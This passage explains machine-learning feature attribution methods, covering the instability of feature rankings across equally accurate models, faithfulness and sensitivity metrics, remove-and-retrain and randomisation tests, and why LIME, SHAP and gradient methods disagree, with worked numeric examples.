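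Direct querying has drawbacks. The user must already have a question, whereas many people turn to attributions because they don't yet know what to ask. A developer who doesn't know that her text classifier relies on the word "Posting" will not think to test it. Attributions may give her useful suspicions, provided that she checks them against the model before acting on them. The applicant usually cannot run the bank's model herself, so she depends on the bank to choose a sensible question and report the answer honestly. Altered inputs, like SHAP's artificial ones, may also be unrealistic, for example if income rises by £10,000 while a closely related feature stays the same.

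### When equally good models rank features differently

The theorem about reading rules is about a single fixed model. Caraker and colleagues consider what happens when the model is retrained. When features are correlated, several models can predict equally well while relying on different features, so a ranking of features that is right for one model is wrong for another.

For example, suppose the outcome is x1 + x2, and both features have mean 0 and variance 1, with a correlation of 0.98. Model A is 1.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 and model B is 0.5·x1 + 1.5·x2. Both have a mean squared error of 0.01, while the variance of the outcome is 3.96, so both are accurate, and equally so. At the input (1, 1), the interventional Shapley values are (1.5, 0.5) for A and (0.5, 1.5) for B.

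Caraker and colleagues call this the Rashomon property, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. A class of models has the property if, for any two features in a correlated group, one model in the class gives the first feature the higher score and another gives it to the second. They then define three properties that a ranking of features might have:

- Faithful: it places feature j above feature k whenever the model's score for j is higher.
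- Stable: it is the same ranking for every model in the class.
- Complete: it decides every pair, so that either j ranks above k or k ranks above j.

"Complete" here means that the ranking has no ties or gaps. It is unrelated to the completeness axiom, under which scores add up to the change in output. The scores are global, such as a feature's average absolute SHAP value over a dataset, though the argument would work for any scores.

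Suppose a ranking is faithful, stable and complete. Because it is complete, it must order x1 and x2, say with x1 first. Because it is stable, it uses the same order for model B. But B gives x2 the higher score, so a faithful ranking must put x2 first, which is a contradiction. If the ranking puts x2 first instead, the same argument applies to model A.

Caraker and colleagues summarise the result as a choice of any two properties out of three, but their definitions do not quite support this. A faithful ranking must put x1 above x2 for model A and x2 above x1 for model B, so no single ranking can be faithful to both, even if it leaves pairs undecided. Declaring a tie does not satisfy the definition either, since each model's scores are unequal. The summary holds only if "faithful" is weakened to mean that the ranking never places a feature above one with a higher score, a condition that a tie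 meets for both models.

The logic is simple with either definition, but the result applies to real models only if they have the Rashomon property. Caraker and colleagues give a symmetry argument that they do. If swapping two features leaves the distribution of the data unchanged, then swapping their roles in any model produces another model with the same expected error and the two features' scores exchanged. When features are truly interchangeable, each should score higher in half of randomly trained models, so their order in any one model is random.

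Two correlated features can keep a stable order when one is clearly more important than the other. In a standard dataset on breast tumours, two measurements called worst perimeter and worst area have a correlation of 0.98, and their order had a flip rate of 48 per cent across retrained models, close to the 50 per cent expected by chance. Another pair in the same data, with a correlation of 0.82 but clearly different importance, had a flip rate of 2 per cent. In loan data from Lending Club, an applicant's age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but age mattered about three times as much, and Caraker and colleagues found no unstable pairs. They also found none when they turned off the random sampling of rows and columns during training, because all 50 models were then identical, but a change in the training data could still reverse the order.

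To see how common the problem is, they trained 20 gradient-boosted tree models, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees, on each of 77 public datasets. In 52 of the datasets (68 per cent), at least one pair of correlated features changed places in more than 10 per cent of the models. The paper's introduction describes this figure as the share of datasets in which the "most important feature" changes, but the survey did not measure that. A dataset counted as unstable even if the only pair to change places was near the bottom of the ranking. Datasets with more features also have more pairs that could qualify, which may partly explain why the share was 35 per cent for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93 per cent for the rest.

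### What the computer checked

Caraker and colleagues wrote their proofs in Lean 4, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. The project contains 305 theorems and lemmas, many of them short, and uses 16 axioms. The proof of the central impossibility result uses none of these axioms and assumes only the Rashomon property. The checking exposed two contradictions in the original assumptions. One came from assuming that any collection of models is balanced between the correlated features, which is false for a collection of copies of one model.

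The check guarantees that the theorems follow from the definitions and assumptions, but not that these describe real models. For gradient-boosted trees, the assumptions imply that the dominant feature of a correlated pair is used 1/(1 − ρ²) times as often as the other, where ρ is the correlation. At a correlation of 0.9 this ratio is 5.3, but in the paper's experiments it ranged from 1.3 to 2.5, depending on the depth of the trees. Caraker and colleagues advise readers to treat such formulas as rough predictions. For the Lasso they derive an infinite ratio at any positive correlation by assuming that it keeps exactly one feature from each correlated group. In practice a Lasso can keep more than one when the correlation is moderate.

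Another of the theorems is that conditional SHAP has the same problem if the features have equal effects and symmetrical causal roles. In the linear example, the conditional Shapley values at (1, 1) are (1.01, 0.99) for model A and (0.99, 1.01) for model B. The order still reverses, but this may matter less than it sounds, because the scores are almost equal and a user who looked at them instead of the ranks would not make much of the difference. Part of the instability therefore comes from turning scores into a ranking.

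Under the theorem, conditional SHAP can settle the order of two features when one has a sufficiently larger effect than the other. The experiments do not establish how much larger it must be. At a correlation of 0.9, with effects that differ by 0.2, the paper reports a flip rate of 48 per cent in one set of results and zero in another. The experiments also used the SHAP package's interventional mode, so they are not a definitive test of conditional attributions, as Caraker and colleagues acknowledge.

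### Averaging over models

DASH, the proposed remedy, trains many models with different random seeds, computes each feature's average absolute SHAP value in every model, and averages the results across the models. For models A and B, this gives (1, 1), a tie between the two features. The bank keeps using its original model for predictions, so only the explanation changes.

Real averages are almost never exactly equal, so the method also needs a rule for declaring ties. For each pair of features, it divides the average difference in their scores by the standard error of that difference, and calls the pair a tie if the result is below 1.96. If two features are truly interchangeable, averaging over more models makes the difference between their averages smaller, but either feature is still equally likely to rank higher, whether the average covers 5 models or 5,000. Only the tie rule stops the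 user from treating that difference as meaningful.

If one feature is slightly more important, averaging will eventually show this, though it may take many models. For the perimeter and area measurements in the tumour data, the flip rate was 45 per cent for both single models and averages of ten, and 30 per cent for averages of 25, the number that Caraker and colleagues generally recommend. They report a rate of zero for averages of 50, but they had trained only 50 models, so every average of 50 was the same and the rate had to be zero. Their formula for the number of models needed to bring the flip rate down to 5 per cent gives about 120 for this pair.

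Training 25 or 120 small tree models may take only minutes, but most organisations cannot train a large neural network that many times. The repeated training is needed most for the pairs of features that are hardest to separate.

A more serious problem is that the average describes a population of models, while a decision usually comes from one of them. If the bank uses model A, raising x1 by one unit adds 1.5 to the output, and raising x2 by one unit adds only 0.5. An applicant who is told that the two features are tied learns about the models the bank might have trained, but not which feature matters more in the model that rejected her. Caraker and colleagues partly accept this point and recommend that people who need to debug a deployed model look at its own SHAP values, with a warning about instability next to them.

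Averaging makes more sense for a scientist who wants to know which measurements tend to predict an outcome, rather than how one particular model predicts it. It may also help a bank that retrains its model often. In a simulation with 6,602 rejected loan applicants and 25 models, the main reason for rejection depended on the model used for 43 per cent of applicants. Two people with identical finances who applied in different months could therefore get different explanations, each accurate for the model in use at the time.

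Caraker and colleagues also suggest reporting one total for a group of correlated features, which avoids much of the conflict. In the linear example, the two scores add up to 2 in both model A and model B, so the total is correct for each, and a single model would have been enough. The total is of little use to an auditor if only one of the two features is a sensitive characteristic, because she needs to know which one the deployed model uses. She can't learn that by retraining, but she can change the sensitive feature alone and see whether the model's output changes.

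## Testing attributions by computation

Researchers test attributions by altering the input or the model and checking whether the output or the attribution changes as it should.

Tests of attributions are indirect because there is usually no true attribution to compare with. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* that anyone who knew what mattered to a network would not need to estimate it. Even for the example model, f(x1, x2) = 2·x1 + x1·x2² at (1, 2), the Shapley values (4, 2) and the Integrated Gradients scores (3.33, 2.67) are both defensible. Each test therefore measures a property that a good attribution should have but that a bad one may also have.

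### Sensitivity, faithfulness and complexity

Bhatt and colleagues propose three measures. Explanation sensitivity, which has nothing to do with the sensitivity axiom, is how much an attribution changes between similar inputs. The calculation takes every case z in the data that lies within a distance r of x and has the same output, and finds the distance D between the two attributions:

Maximum sensitivity = max over z of D( g(f, x), g(f, z) )

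Average sensitivity = mean over z of D( g(f, x), g(f, z) )

Low values are considered better because two nearly identical applicants with the same result should get nearly the same explanation. A rule that always returns zeros would therefore get a perfect score. But attributions should sometimes differ even when the outputs match, because a model can reach the same output in different ways. The example model returns 6 at both (1, 2) and (2, 1), but the Shapley values are (4, 2) at the first input and (5, 1) at the second. These attributions are 1.41 apart, and they should differ because the model's first term contributes 2 at the first input and 4 at the second. *Rethinking Robustness* (2025) also warns that measures of this kind can penalise changes in attribution unfairly.

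Faithfulness is a correlation. The test picks many sets S of k features, sets the features in each set to a baseline, and compares the fall in output with the total score of those features:

Faithfulness = corr over S of ( Σ φi for i in S , f(x) − f(x with S at baseline) )

In the two-feature example with k = 1, removing x1 lowers the output by 6 and removing x2 lowers it by 4. The Shapley values and Integrated Gradients both rank x1 first and get a correlation of +1, while gradient times input, which gives (6, 8), gets −1. With only two sets, the correlation can only be +1 or −1. It does not depend on the scale of the attributions, so (400, 200) scores the same as (4, 2).

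Complexity is the entropy of the scores. If pi is feature i's share of the total absolute score, |φi| / Σ|φj|, then

Complexity = −Σ pi · ln(pi)

It is 0 when one feature has the whole score and ln(d) when all d features have equal scores. In the example it is about 0.64 for the Shapley values and 0.69 for Integrated Gradients, close to the maximum of 0.693 for two features. A low value means the attribution is easy to read, but it doesn't show whether the attribution is right, because the formula doesn't involve the model.

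Bhatt and colleagues measured faithfulness and sensitivity for six methods on neural networks trained on three datasets: Adult (US census records), Iris (flower measurements) and MIMIC (intensive-care records, used to predict sepsis). Each pair of faithfulness figures in the table gives the result with a baseline of zero, then with the training average as the baseline. The test removed two features at a time for Adult and Iris, and 20 for MIMIC.

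| Method | Faithfulness, Adult | Faithfulness, Iris | Faithfulness, MIMIC | Max. sensitivity, Adult | Max. sensitivity, Iris | Max. sensitivity, MIMIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP (regression) | 0.62 / 0.60 | 0.67 / 0.68 | 0.37 / 0.47 | 0.060 | 0.310 | 0.006 |
| Shapley sampling | 0.46 / 0.27 | 0.32 / 0.36 | 0.38 / 0.45 | 0.191 | 0.477 | 0.083 |
| Plain gradient | 0.30 / 0.53 | 0.14 / 0.16 | 0.28 / 0.63 | 0.060 | 0.068 | 0.028 |
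| Gradient times input | 0.38 / 0.39 | 0.27 / 0.30 | 0.59 / 0.43 | 0.086 | 0.298 | 0.077 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.47 / 0.33 | 0.60 / 0.57 | 0.68 / 0.51 | 0.019 | 0.495 | 0.019 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.58 / 0.43 | 0.46 / 0.48 | 0.43 / 0.45 | 0.074 | 0.850 | 0.135 |

SHAP was the most faithful method on the two smaller datasets, but no method was best throughout. Integrated Gradients was the least sensitive method on Adult and the second most sensitive on Iris. On MIMIC, the plain gradient was the least faithful method with a zero baseline and the most faithful with an average one. Results also depended on the number of features removed. DeepLIFT's faithfulness on MIMIC was 0.84 with sets of 10 and 0.43 with sets of 20. SHAP and Shapley sampling both approximate Shapley values, so the gap between them probably comes largely from how they estimate those values.

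### Combining methods

Since no method is best on everything, Bhatt and colleagues propose combining several. The simplest combination is a weighted average of two methods, w·g1 + (1 − w)·g2. They prove that its average sensitivity is at most the same weighted average of the two methods' sensitivities. They also describe the combination as at most as sensitive as any of the methods alone, which does not follow. If one method's scores never change between neighbours and another's change by 1, an equal mixture changes by 0.5, so it is more sensitive than the first method alone.

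A similar proof shows that the averaged explanation is no farther from the optimal explanation than the individual methods' explanations are on average. This gives some protection to a user who can't tell which method is best, but it assumes that there is one optimal explanation, and averaging doesn't remove errors that the methods share.

Averaging can also make an explanation harder to read. The attributions (−1, 0) and (0, 1) each have only one nonzero value, so both have a complexity of 0, the lowest possible. Their average is (−0.5, 0.5), which has the highest possible complexity for two features, 0.693.

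To avoid this, Bhatt and colleagues designed two procedures that move from the individual attributions towards the average only as long as complexity does not rise. Neither procedure checks the model while doing this. For one image of a handwritten digit, the simplest single method had a complexity of 3.688, and the procedures reduced it to 3.575 and 3.208.

Bhatt and colleagues also propose AVA, a method for lowering sensitivity. It explains a case by averaging the Shapley values of its nearest neighbours in the data, giving closer neighbours more weight. They compare this with a doctor who reasons from past patients. Average sensitivity fell from 0.16 to 0.07 on Adult, from 0.22 to 0.13 on Iris and from 0.47 to 0.31 on MIMIC, as one would expect, because similar cases share many neighbours. But the scores describe how the model treated the neighbours, so AVA is likely to hide any unusual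 treatment of the case being explained. The comparison with SHAP covers sensitivity and complexity, not faithfulness.

### Infidelity

A correlation checks only whether scores and changes in output rise and fall together. Infidelity, which *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) introduced, checks their size as well. It draws random changes I to the input and averages the squared error in the change that the scores predict:

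Infidelity = E[ ( φ·I − [ f(x) − f(x − I) ] )² ]

If the changes only switch features off, φ·I is the sum of those features' scores. The table gives the result for the example model, first when the test removes one feature at random, and then when it is equally likely to remove x1, x2 or both.

| Attribution | One feature removed | One or both removed |
|---|---|---|
| Removing one at a time (6, 4) | 0.00 | 5.33 |
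| Shapley values (4, 2) | 4.00 | 2.67 |
| Integrated Gradients (3.33, 2.67) | 4.44 | 2.96 |
| Gradient times input (6, 8) | 8.00 | 26.67 |

Which attributions score best depends on which removals the test includes. If the test weights removals as KernelSHAP does, Shapley values always score best, because KernelSHAP finds them by minimising the same squared error. If the changes are tiny and φ is a list of slopes, the plain gradient scores best instead.

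Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, find a similar equivalence in a procedure from researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo. The procedure picks the reasons to put in a loan-denial notice by choosing the groups of features with the largest Shapley values. For notices of a fixed length, that choice also maximises a particular faithfulness correlation, so a bank that used this correlation to check its notices would always pass.

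### Removing features and retraining

A problem with every test that removes features is that the altered inputs may be unlike anything the model saw in training. When Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with a constant colour, a network's accuracy fell from 76.68 per cent to 0.5 per cent. New networks trained on similarly altered photographs reached 63.53 per cent. Most of the information was therefore still there, and the first network's accuracy fell mainly because the images were unfamiliar to it.

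The ROAR (remove and retrain) test removes the highest-scoring pixels from every training and test image, trains new networks on the result and measures their accuracy. The better the attribution, the further accuracy should fall. The test was first tried on artificial data in which only four of 16 features were informative, using a deliberately wrong ranking that put those four last. Accuracy held until the test began removing the informative features, whereas without retraining it fell quickly even while only uninformative features were being removed, which made the wrong ranking look good.

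On three large image collections, plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation (a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network) did no better than choosing pixels at random. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine many noisy gradient estimates, did much better.

These results are weaker evidence against the attributions than they appear, because ROAR tests a newly trained network, not the one that the attribution explained. Suppose two regions of an image carry the same information and the original network used only one. A correct attribution leads the test to remove that region, but the new network can learn to use the other. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge both limits.

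Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, identify a further flaw in how ROAR handles negative scores. Suppose that wheels appear in photographs of cars and lorries, but count more towards "lorry". In a photograph of a car, the wheels can then get a negative score for "car", so ROAR leaves them in. In a photograph of a lorry, their score is positive, so ROAR removes them. Only cars have wheels in the altered data, and a new network can recognise a car by its wheels alone. Its accuracy therefore stays high, which ROAR wrongly counts against the attribution.

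Their remedy is to keep the highest-scoring features instead of removing them, and to adjust only the network's last layer instead of training a new network. With a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training passes, this is about 100 times faster. Under this test, Integrated Gradients beat both plain gradients and SmoothGrad on three small image datasets. On ImageNet, methods with an explicit baseline generally did better for a ResNet50 network, but for SwinT, a transformer, Integrated Gradients was almost indistinguishable from random.

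I don't think the small-scale result independently supports Integrated Gradients. For theoretical reasons, Cai and colleagues expected the method to perform best, and they treat that result as a sign that the new test works. The test also removes features by setting them to the same baseline that Integrated Gradients uses.

They suggest that the failure on SwinT may occur because contributions cancel along the straight path. In their example, Integrated Gradients gives both features zero for the model (x1 − x2)² at (1, 1) with a zero baseline. They propose averaging over several paths, but that can't help in this example if the method stays symmetric. The output is 0 at both the input and the baseline, so any method that satisfies completeness and symmetry must give both features zero. Whatever the reason for the failure, adding noise to the path did restore performance on SwinT.

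Other researchers have found further problems with retraining tests. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent bias towards blurry maps. According to the review *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), ROAR and most tests without retraining rank methods differently depending on whether they remove the most or least relevant features first.

### Randomising the model

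In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) kept the image the same and replaced the network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down. They compared the maps before and after, because a map that explains what the network has learned should change when that learning is removed.

When Adebayo and colleagues randomised a network, maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed. Maps from guided backpropagation, and from its combination with Grad-CAM, stayed almost the same however much of the network was randomised. These maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that uses no trained model. A developer looking for a fault in a network would learn little from them.

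The results for Integrated Gradients and gradient times input depended on how the maps were compared. The outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized, and the rank correlation of the absolute scores also stayed high. When the scores kept their signs, the correlation dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. Both methods multiply gradients by the input or by its difference from a baseline, so the picture's shapes appear in the map even when the gradients are meaningless.

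A second version of the test trains a network on shuffled labels, so that it can only memorise its training images. Maps from guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit. With Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, the signs of the attributions changed but the digit remained visible. Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst could mistake such a map for a genuine explanation.

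*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) later showed that the test's outcome depends on the data and the task. If a photograph contains one large object, a sensible map and a meaningless one may both highlight it. The paper therefore used images containing two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed this version because it highlighted the relevant object for the trained network and gave a visibly different map for a random one. Its original failure is thus weaker evidence against the method than it first seemed. Passing is also weak evidence, since a method that used the network's weights to generate random noise would pass.

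### The baseline, chosen twice

A test that removes features needs its own baseline, in addition to the attribution's. In the example model, moving the attribution's baseline from (0, 0) to (1, 0) changes the Shapley values from (4, 2) to (0, 4). A faithfulness test that removes one feature at a time and uses (0, 0) gives the first attribution a score of +1 and the second −1. If the test uses (1, 0), removing x1 changes nothing and removing x2 lowers the output by 4, so the two scores swap. Each attribution therefore passes only when the test uses the same baseline.

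*Back to the Baseline* proves that the choice of how to change pixels favours particular methods even for linear models. It uses the deletion test, which replaces pixels in order of their scores and tracks how fast the output falls. If the replacement value is zero, the best methods are gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and RISE, which hides random parts of an image. If the test adds uniform noise instead, plain gradients and SmoothGrad are best. For example, in the model 3·x1 + x2 at (1, 5), setting x2 to zero lowers the output by 5, while setting x1 to zero lowers it by 3. But the same amount of noise changes the output three times as much when added to x1 as when added to x2.

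For a ResNet50 network, the deletion test's ranking of more than 15 methods changed substantially with the baseline. The reverse test, insertion, starts from an image containing only the baseline and restores the highest-scoring pixels first. Its rankings were more stable, but 80 per cent of the insertion score came from images unlike the training data, so the stability may mainly reflect which methods restore a normal-looking picture soonest. None of the usual baselines both removed the information and kept the image realistic. Some were so far from neutral that the network confidently recognised a class in an image containing only the baseline.

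### Measures that rank methods differently

Measures called "faithfulness" do not all measure the same thing. In *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) found that papers use the same term for different quantities and different terms for the same quantity.

Shanklin and colleagues construct a case in which a different attribution scores best on each of three such measures. The model has four features and an output of 20, and removing each feature alone lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1. The measures are infidelity, sufficiency (how far the output falls if only the top two features remain) and comprehensiveness (how far it falls if those two are removed).

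| Attribution | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 28 | 14 | 19 |

None of the measures is wrong. The first attribution predicts the effect of removing any single feature, the second identifies the pair that best supports the output by itself, and the third identifies the pair whose removal affects the output most. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that requiring an explanation to be "faithful" is incomplete without specifying what it claims about the model, and that the explanation's use should determine this. In examples from Subhash and colleagues, a loan applicant needs a list without false leads, while a scientist looking for new protein interactions may prefer some false leads to a missed discovery.

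Disagreements also occur on real data. In *BEExAI*, Sithakoul, Meftah and Feutry (2024) compared methods on about 50 tabular datasets with nine measures. For neural networks, Shapley sampling came first on more than 59 per cent of the datasets on each of four faithfulness measures. It probably helped that Shapley sampling, like those measures, works by removing features. Plain gradients came first most often on infidelity (45 per cent) and sensitivity (52 per cent), and LIME gave the simplest explanations.

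A method can rank first on a metric by a margin too small to mean much. On a dataset of diamond prices, plain gradients had the best infidelity of the six methods but by far the lowest faithfulness correlation, 0.30 against 0.88 for Shapley sampling. The two methods' infidelity scores were 0.098 and 0.102, a gap about as large as the variation between runs.

More recent work has not produced an agreed measure. Sarpong and Commey report that evaluations on the same benchmarks produce incompatible conclusions about which method is most faithful. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) shows how much results also depend on the data. On Californian house prices, the rank correlation between SHAP scores and the model's behaviour averaged about 0.62, and ranged from 0.58 to 0.66 across equally good models. On a dataset with 11 correlated chemical measurements, it was about 0.3, still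 well above the zero expected from random scores. A method's benchmark result on one dataset is therefore a poor guide to its performance on another.

### Models with known behaviour

According to *XAI-Units* (2025), most measures only roughly show how a method compares with others, because there are no true attributions to judge it against. *XAI-Units* instead uses unit tests, which check a method on models built to behave in a known way. Such tests can reveal clear mistakes, though not how a joint effect should be divided.

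Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez (2020), in *On quantitative aspects of model interpretability*, propose counting the features that the model uses but that score zero, plus the features that it ignores but that receive a nonzero score. They also tested LIME on a decision tree that identifies the copyists of a twelfth-century Bible from their writing patterns. The tree's rules are readable, so they could check LIME's explanation of one prediction against them. Given the original features, LIME ranked the ones that the tree used at the top, with the right signs.

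They then overwrote three randomly chosen features with a meaningless value, and LIME got some of the signs wrong. Yet LIME's reported R² for its own fit rose from 0.13 to 0.39, so a user who relied on it would have preferred the worse explanation. Sarpong and Commey note that people can also make attributions misleading on purpose.

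## How often methods disagree, and why

An analyst can run LIME, SHAP and a gradient method on the same prediction in a few minutes, and the results often conflict. Faithfulness tests don't always show which result to believe. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022, revised 2024), Krishna, Han and colleagues studied how often this happens and what people do about it. They interviewed data scientists, used their answers to define measures of agreement, applied those measures to six methods, and asked people to choose between conflicting explanations.

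### What data scientists count as disagreement

The 25 interviewees worked at three American companies in technology and finance, and all of them used local explanations in their daily work. Twenty-two (88 per cent) said that they almost always run several methods on the same prediction, and 21 (84 per cent) had often seen the methods disagree in some way. Krishna and colleagues recruited the interviewees through their companies' explainable machine learning groups, so both figures are probably higher than among data scientists in general.

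All but one participant said that scores from different methods are not directly comparable, since LIME's scores are the coefficients of a linear fit and SHAP's are Shapley values. They instead compared which features ranked highest (21 people), whether each score was positive or negative (19), and the order of the top features (18). Sixteen also checked the order of particular features, such as whether salary mattered more than credit score in a loan decision.

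One interviewee described a loan denial in which one method showed a past bankruptcy counting towards the denial and another showed it counting against the denial. The interviewee would trust the model's prediction given the first explanation but not the second.

### Six measures of agreement

Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. A feature's rank is its place when all features are ordered by the absolute size of their scores, and the top k features are those ranked 1 to k. The last column of the table applies the measures to a small example with k = 3. Method A gives income +8, debt −6, age +4 and savings +2. Method B gives income −5, debt −3, age +1 and savings −4.

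| Measure | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Features in both top-k sets, divided by k | 2/3 |
| Rank agreement | Features in both sets with the same rank, divided by k | 1/3 |
| Sign agreement | Features in both sets with the same sign, divided by k | 1/3 |
| Signed rank agreement | Features in both sets with the same rank and sign, divided by k | 0 |
| Rank correlation | Spearman correlation between the two sets of ranks | 0.4 |
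| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of feature pairs that both methods put in the same order | 4/6 |

Both methods rank income first but with opposite signs, and both give debt a negative score but at different ranks. No feature matches on both counts, so signed rank agreement is 0. The last two measures can cover all the features or only those that interest the user. With n features, the Spearman correlation is

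ρ = 1 − 6·Σδ² / (n³ − n)

where δ is the difference between a feature's two ranks. In the example Σδ² is 6 and n is 4, which gives 1 − 36/60 = 0.4.

Chance agreement differs widely between the measures. Two methods that ordered d features at random would average k/d on feature agreement, 1/d on rank agreement and 1/2 on pairwise rank agreement. Krishna and colleagues treat any score below 0.75 on these measures as non-trivial disagreement. With seven features and k = 5, random orders would average 0.71 on feature agreement, and the score can never fall below 0.6 because any two sets of five features must share at least three.

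Rank agreement, by contrast, is strict. If two methods list the same words in the same order, except that one puts an extra word at the top, every other word in that list moves down a place. With k = 11, rank agreement is then 0, while feature agreement is 10/11. Krishna and colleagues also tried a version that gives partial credit for nearby ranks, which would give 0.83 here. On their data, agreement was higher with this version than with the strict one.

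### Disagreement on real data

The comparison used four datasets. COMPAS has seven features on 4,937 criminal defendants, each rated by a commercial tool as at low or high risk of reoffending. German Credit has 20 features on 1,000 loan applicants. AG News contains sentences from news articles on four topics, and ImageNet contains photographs of a thousand kinds of object. The models for COMPAS and German Credit, the two tabular datasets, were a logistic regression, a neural network, a random forest and gradient-boosted trees. The model for the news was an LSTM (a network that reads a text word by word), and the model for the photographs was a ResNet-18 network.

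The six methods were LIME, KernelSHAP, plain gradients, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad. Only LIME and KernelSHAP can explain the tree models. For methods that rely on samples or steps, Krishna and colleagues used either enough samples or steps that adding more barely changed the scores, or far more than earlier work recommends, so random error should account for little of the disagreement.

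For the COMPAS neural network, 14 of the 15 possible pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation for at least some defendants. For those defendants, features that ranked high under one method tended to rank low under the other. The average correlation was not necessarily negative, and some pairs agreed well throughout. Plain gradients agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed strongly with Integrated Gradients, but both methods in the first pair disagreed with both in the second.

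The methods disagreed more on text. When their top 11 words were compared (k = 11), about a quarter of an average sentence, most pairs of methods had a rank agreement below 0.1. Chance would give about 0.02, so some of these low values may reflect a little real agreement. Plain gradients and gradient times input shared 61 per cent of their top words, compared with the 25 per cent expected by chance. LIME's average rank correlation with the other methods was 0.27, and KernelSHAP's was 0.11.

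On photographs, agreement depended on whether the methods scored regions or single pixels. LIME and KernelSHAP scored whole regions, taken from existing outlines of the objects in each picture. They agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.90, a feature agreement of 0.95 and a signed rank agreement of 0.82. Such pictures usually contain only a few objects, which leaves little room for disagreement. The gradient methods scored single pixels, and the rankings from Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad were almost uncorrelated (0.001).

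Methods disagreed as much or more on the neural networks as on the logistic regressions. Krishna and colleagues suggest that a complex model makes it harder for any method to find the true explanation, so different methods produce different false ones. The number of features seemed to matter less. Disagreement did not change drastically across four tabular datasets with 7 to 128 features, though LIME and KernelSHAP had much lower rank correlations with the other methods on the dataset with the most features.

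### How people choose

The online study also had 25 participants, 13 from universities and 12 from companies. Twelve of the 25 had already taken part in the interviews, so the two studies are not independent. Each participant saw five pairs of explanations for the COMPAS neural network, chosen because they differed strongly, and rated how much the explanations in each pair agreed. In 68 per cent of the answers, participants said the explanations mostly or completely disagreed.

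Participants who saw some disagreement then chose which explanation to rely on or, in 38 per cent of cases, answered "it depends". They chose KernelSHAP 66.7 per cent of the time when it was one of the two conflicting methods, and gradient times input only 7.0 per cent of the time. People from companies preferred KernelSHAP more strongly (80 per cent) than academics did (60 per cent). These figures come from only 125 judgements (25 people with five pairs each), or about eight for each of the 15 possible pairs.

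Participants' reasons fell into three main groups. In 33 per cent of cases, they said that one method was better in general, because of its theory or because its paper was newer. In 32 per cent, they said that one explanation fitted their intuition better. In 23 per cent, they said that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data, often without giving a further reason.

None of these is good evidence about the model. A newer method may not suit the question, and gradient methods also work on tabular data if the model is a neural network. Relying on intuition is the riskiest of the three, because people often want an explanation to find out whether the model is doing something unexpected. One participant remarked that gradient times input gave weight only to age and race, both sensitive features, which could be a sign of biased data. If the model does rely on race, an analyst who prefers the more reasonable-looking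 explanation will miss it.

Krishna and colleagues also asked participants about their own work. Twenty had used explanation methods before, and 19 of them answered the questions about disagreement. Fourteen said they encountered it in practice. Of the other five, three had never really paid attention to it.

Among the 14 participants who had encountered disagreement between methods, half resolved it with personal rules, such as choosing a favourite method or the one with the best-documented software. Another 36 per cent had no answer, and some hoped researchers would supply one. The other two people (14 per cent) suggested measuring the faithfulness of each explanation. The paper's headline figure of 86 per cent of participants combines the first two groups, but that is 12 people out of 14. These two groups also need different help, because people with personal rules may not think they have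 a problem.

*The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) notes that there are now so many measures of faithfulness to choose from that users are unsure how to proceed.

### Disagreement without error

Attribution methods disagree even about models that are simple enough to read, so failure to find the true explanation cannot be the only reason they disagree. In a logistic regression, plain gradients and SmoothGrad rank features by the size of their coefficients, while gradient times input and Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline rank them by coefficient times value. Suppose age has a coefficient of −0.1 and previous offences a coefficient of 0.5, and a defendant is 40 with two previous offences. Previous offences rank first by coefficient (0.5 against 0.1), but age ranks first by coefficient times value (4 against 1).

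This explains the pattern in the COMPAS results, where each method agreed with its partner and disagreed with the other pair. It can also explain why two methods give the same feature opposite signs. If an analyst rescales the data so that each feature averages zero, below-average values become negative. A feature with a positive coefficient and a below-average value then gets a positive gradient but a negative gradient-times-input score. Both scores are correct, because raising the feature would raise the output, and its current low value keeps the output down.

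The same thing happens with the example model f(x1, x2) = 2·x1 + x1·x2² at the input (1, 2). The table lists the model's attributions from the earlier sections, with a zero baseline except in the last row.

| Method | x1 | x2 | What the scores describe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 6 | 4 | Rate of change at the input |
| SmoothGrad (noise of 0.5) | 6.25 | 4 | Average rate of change around the input |
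| Gradient times input | 6 | 8 | Rate of change times the feature's value |
| Removing one at a time | 6 | 4 | Fall in output when that feature alone becomes 0 |
| LIME (weight halved per removal) | 4.67 | 2.67 | Linear fit that favours copies close to the input |
| Integrated Gradients | 3.33 | 2.67 | Shares of the rise from 0 to 6, with both features moving together |
| Shapley values | 4 | 2 | Shares of the same rise, with features joining one at a time |
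| Shapley values, baseline (1, 0) | 0 | 4 | Shares of the rise from 2 to 6 |

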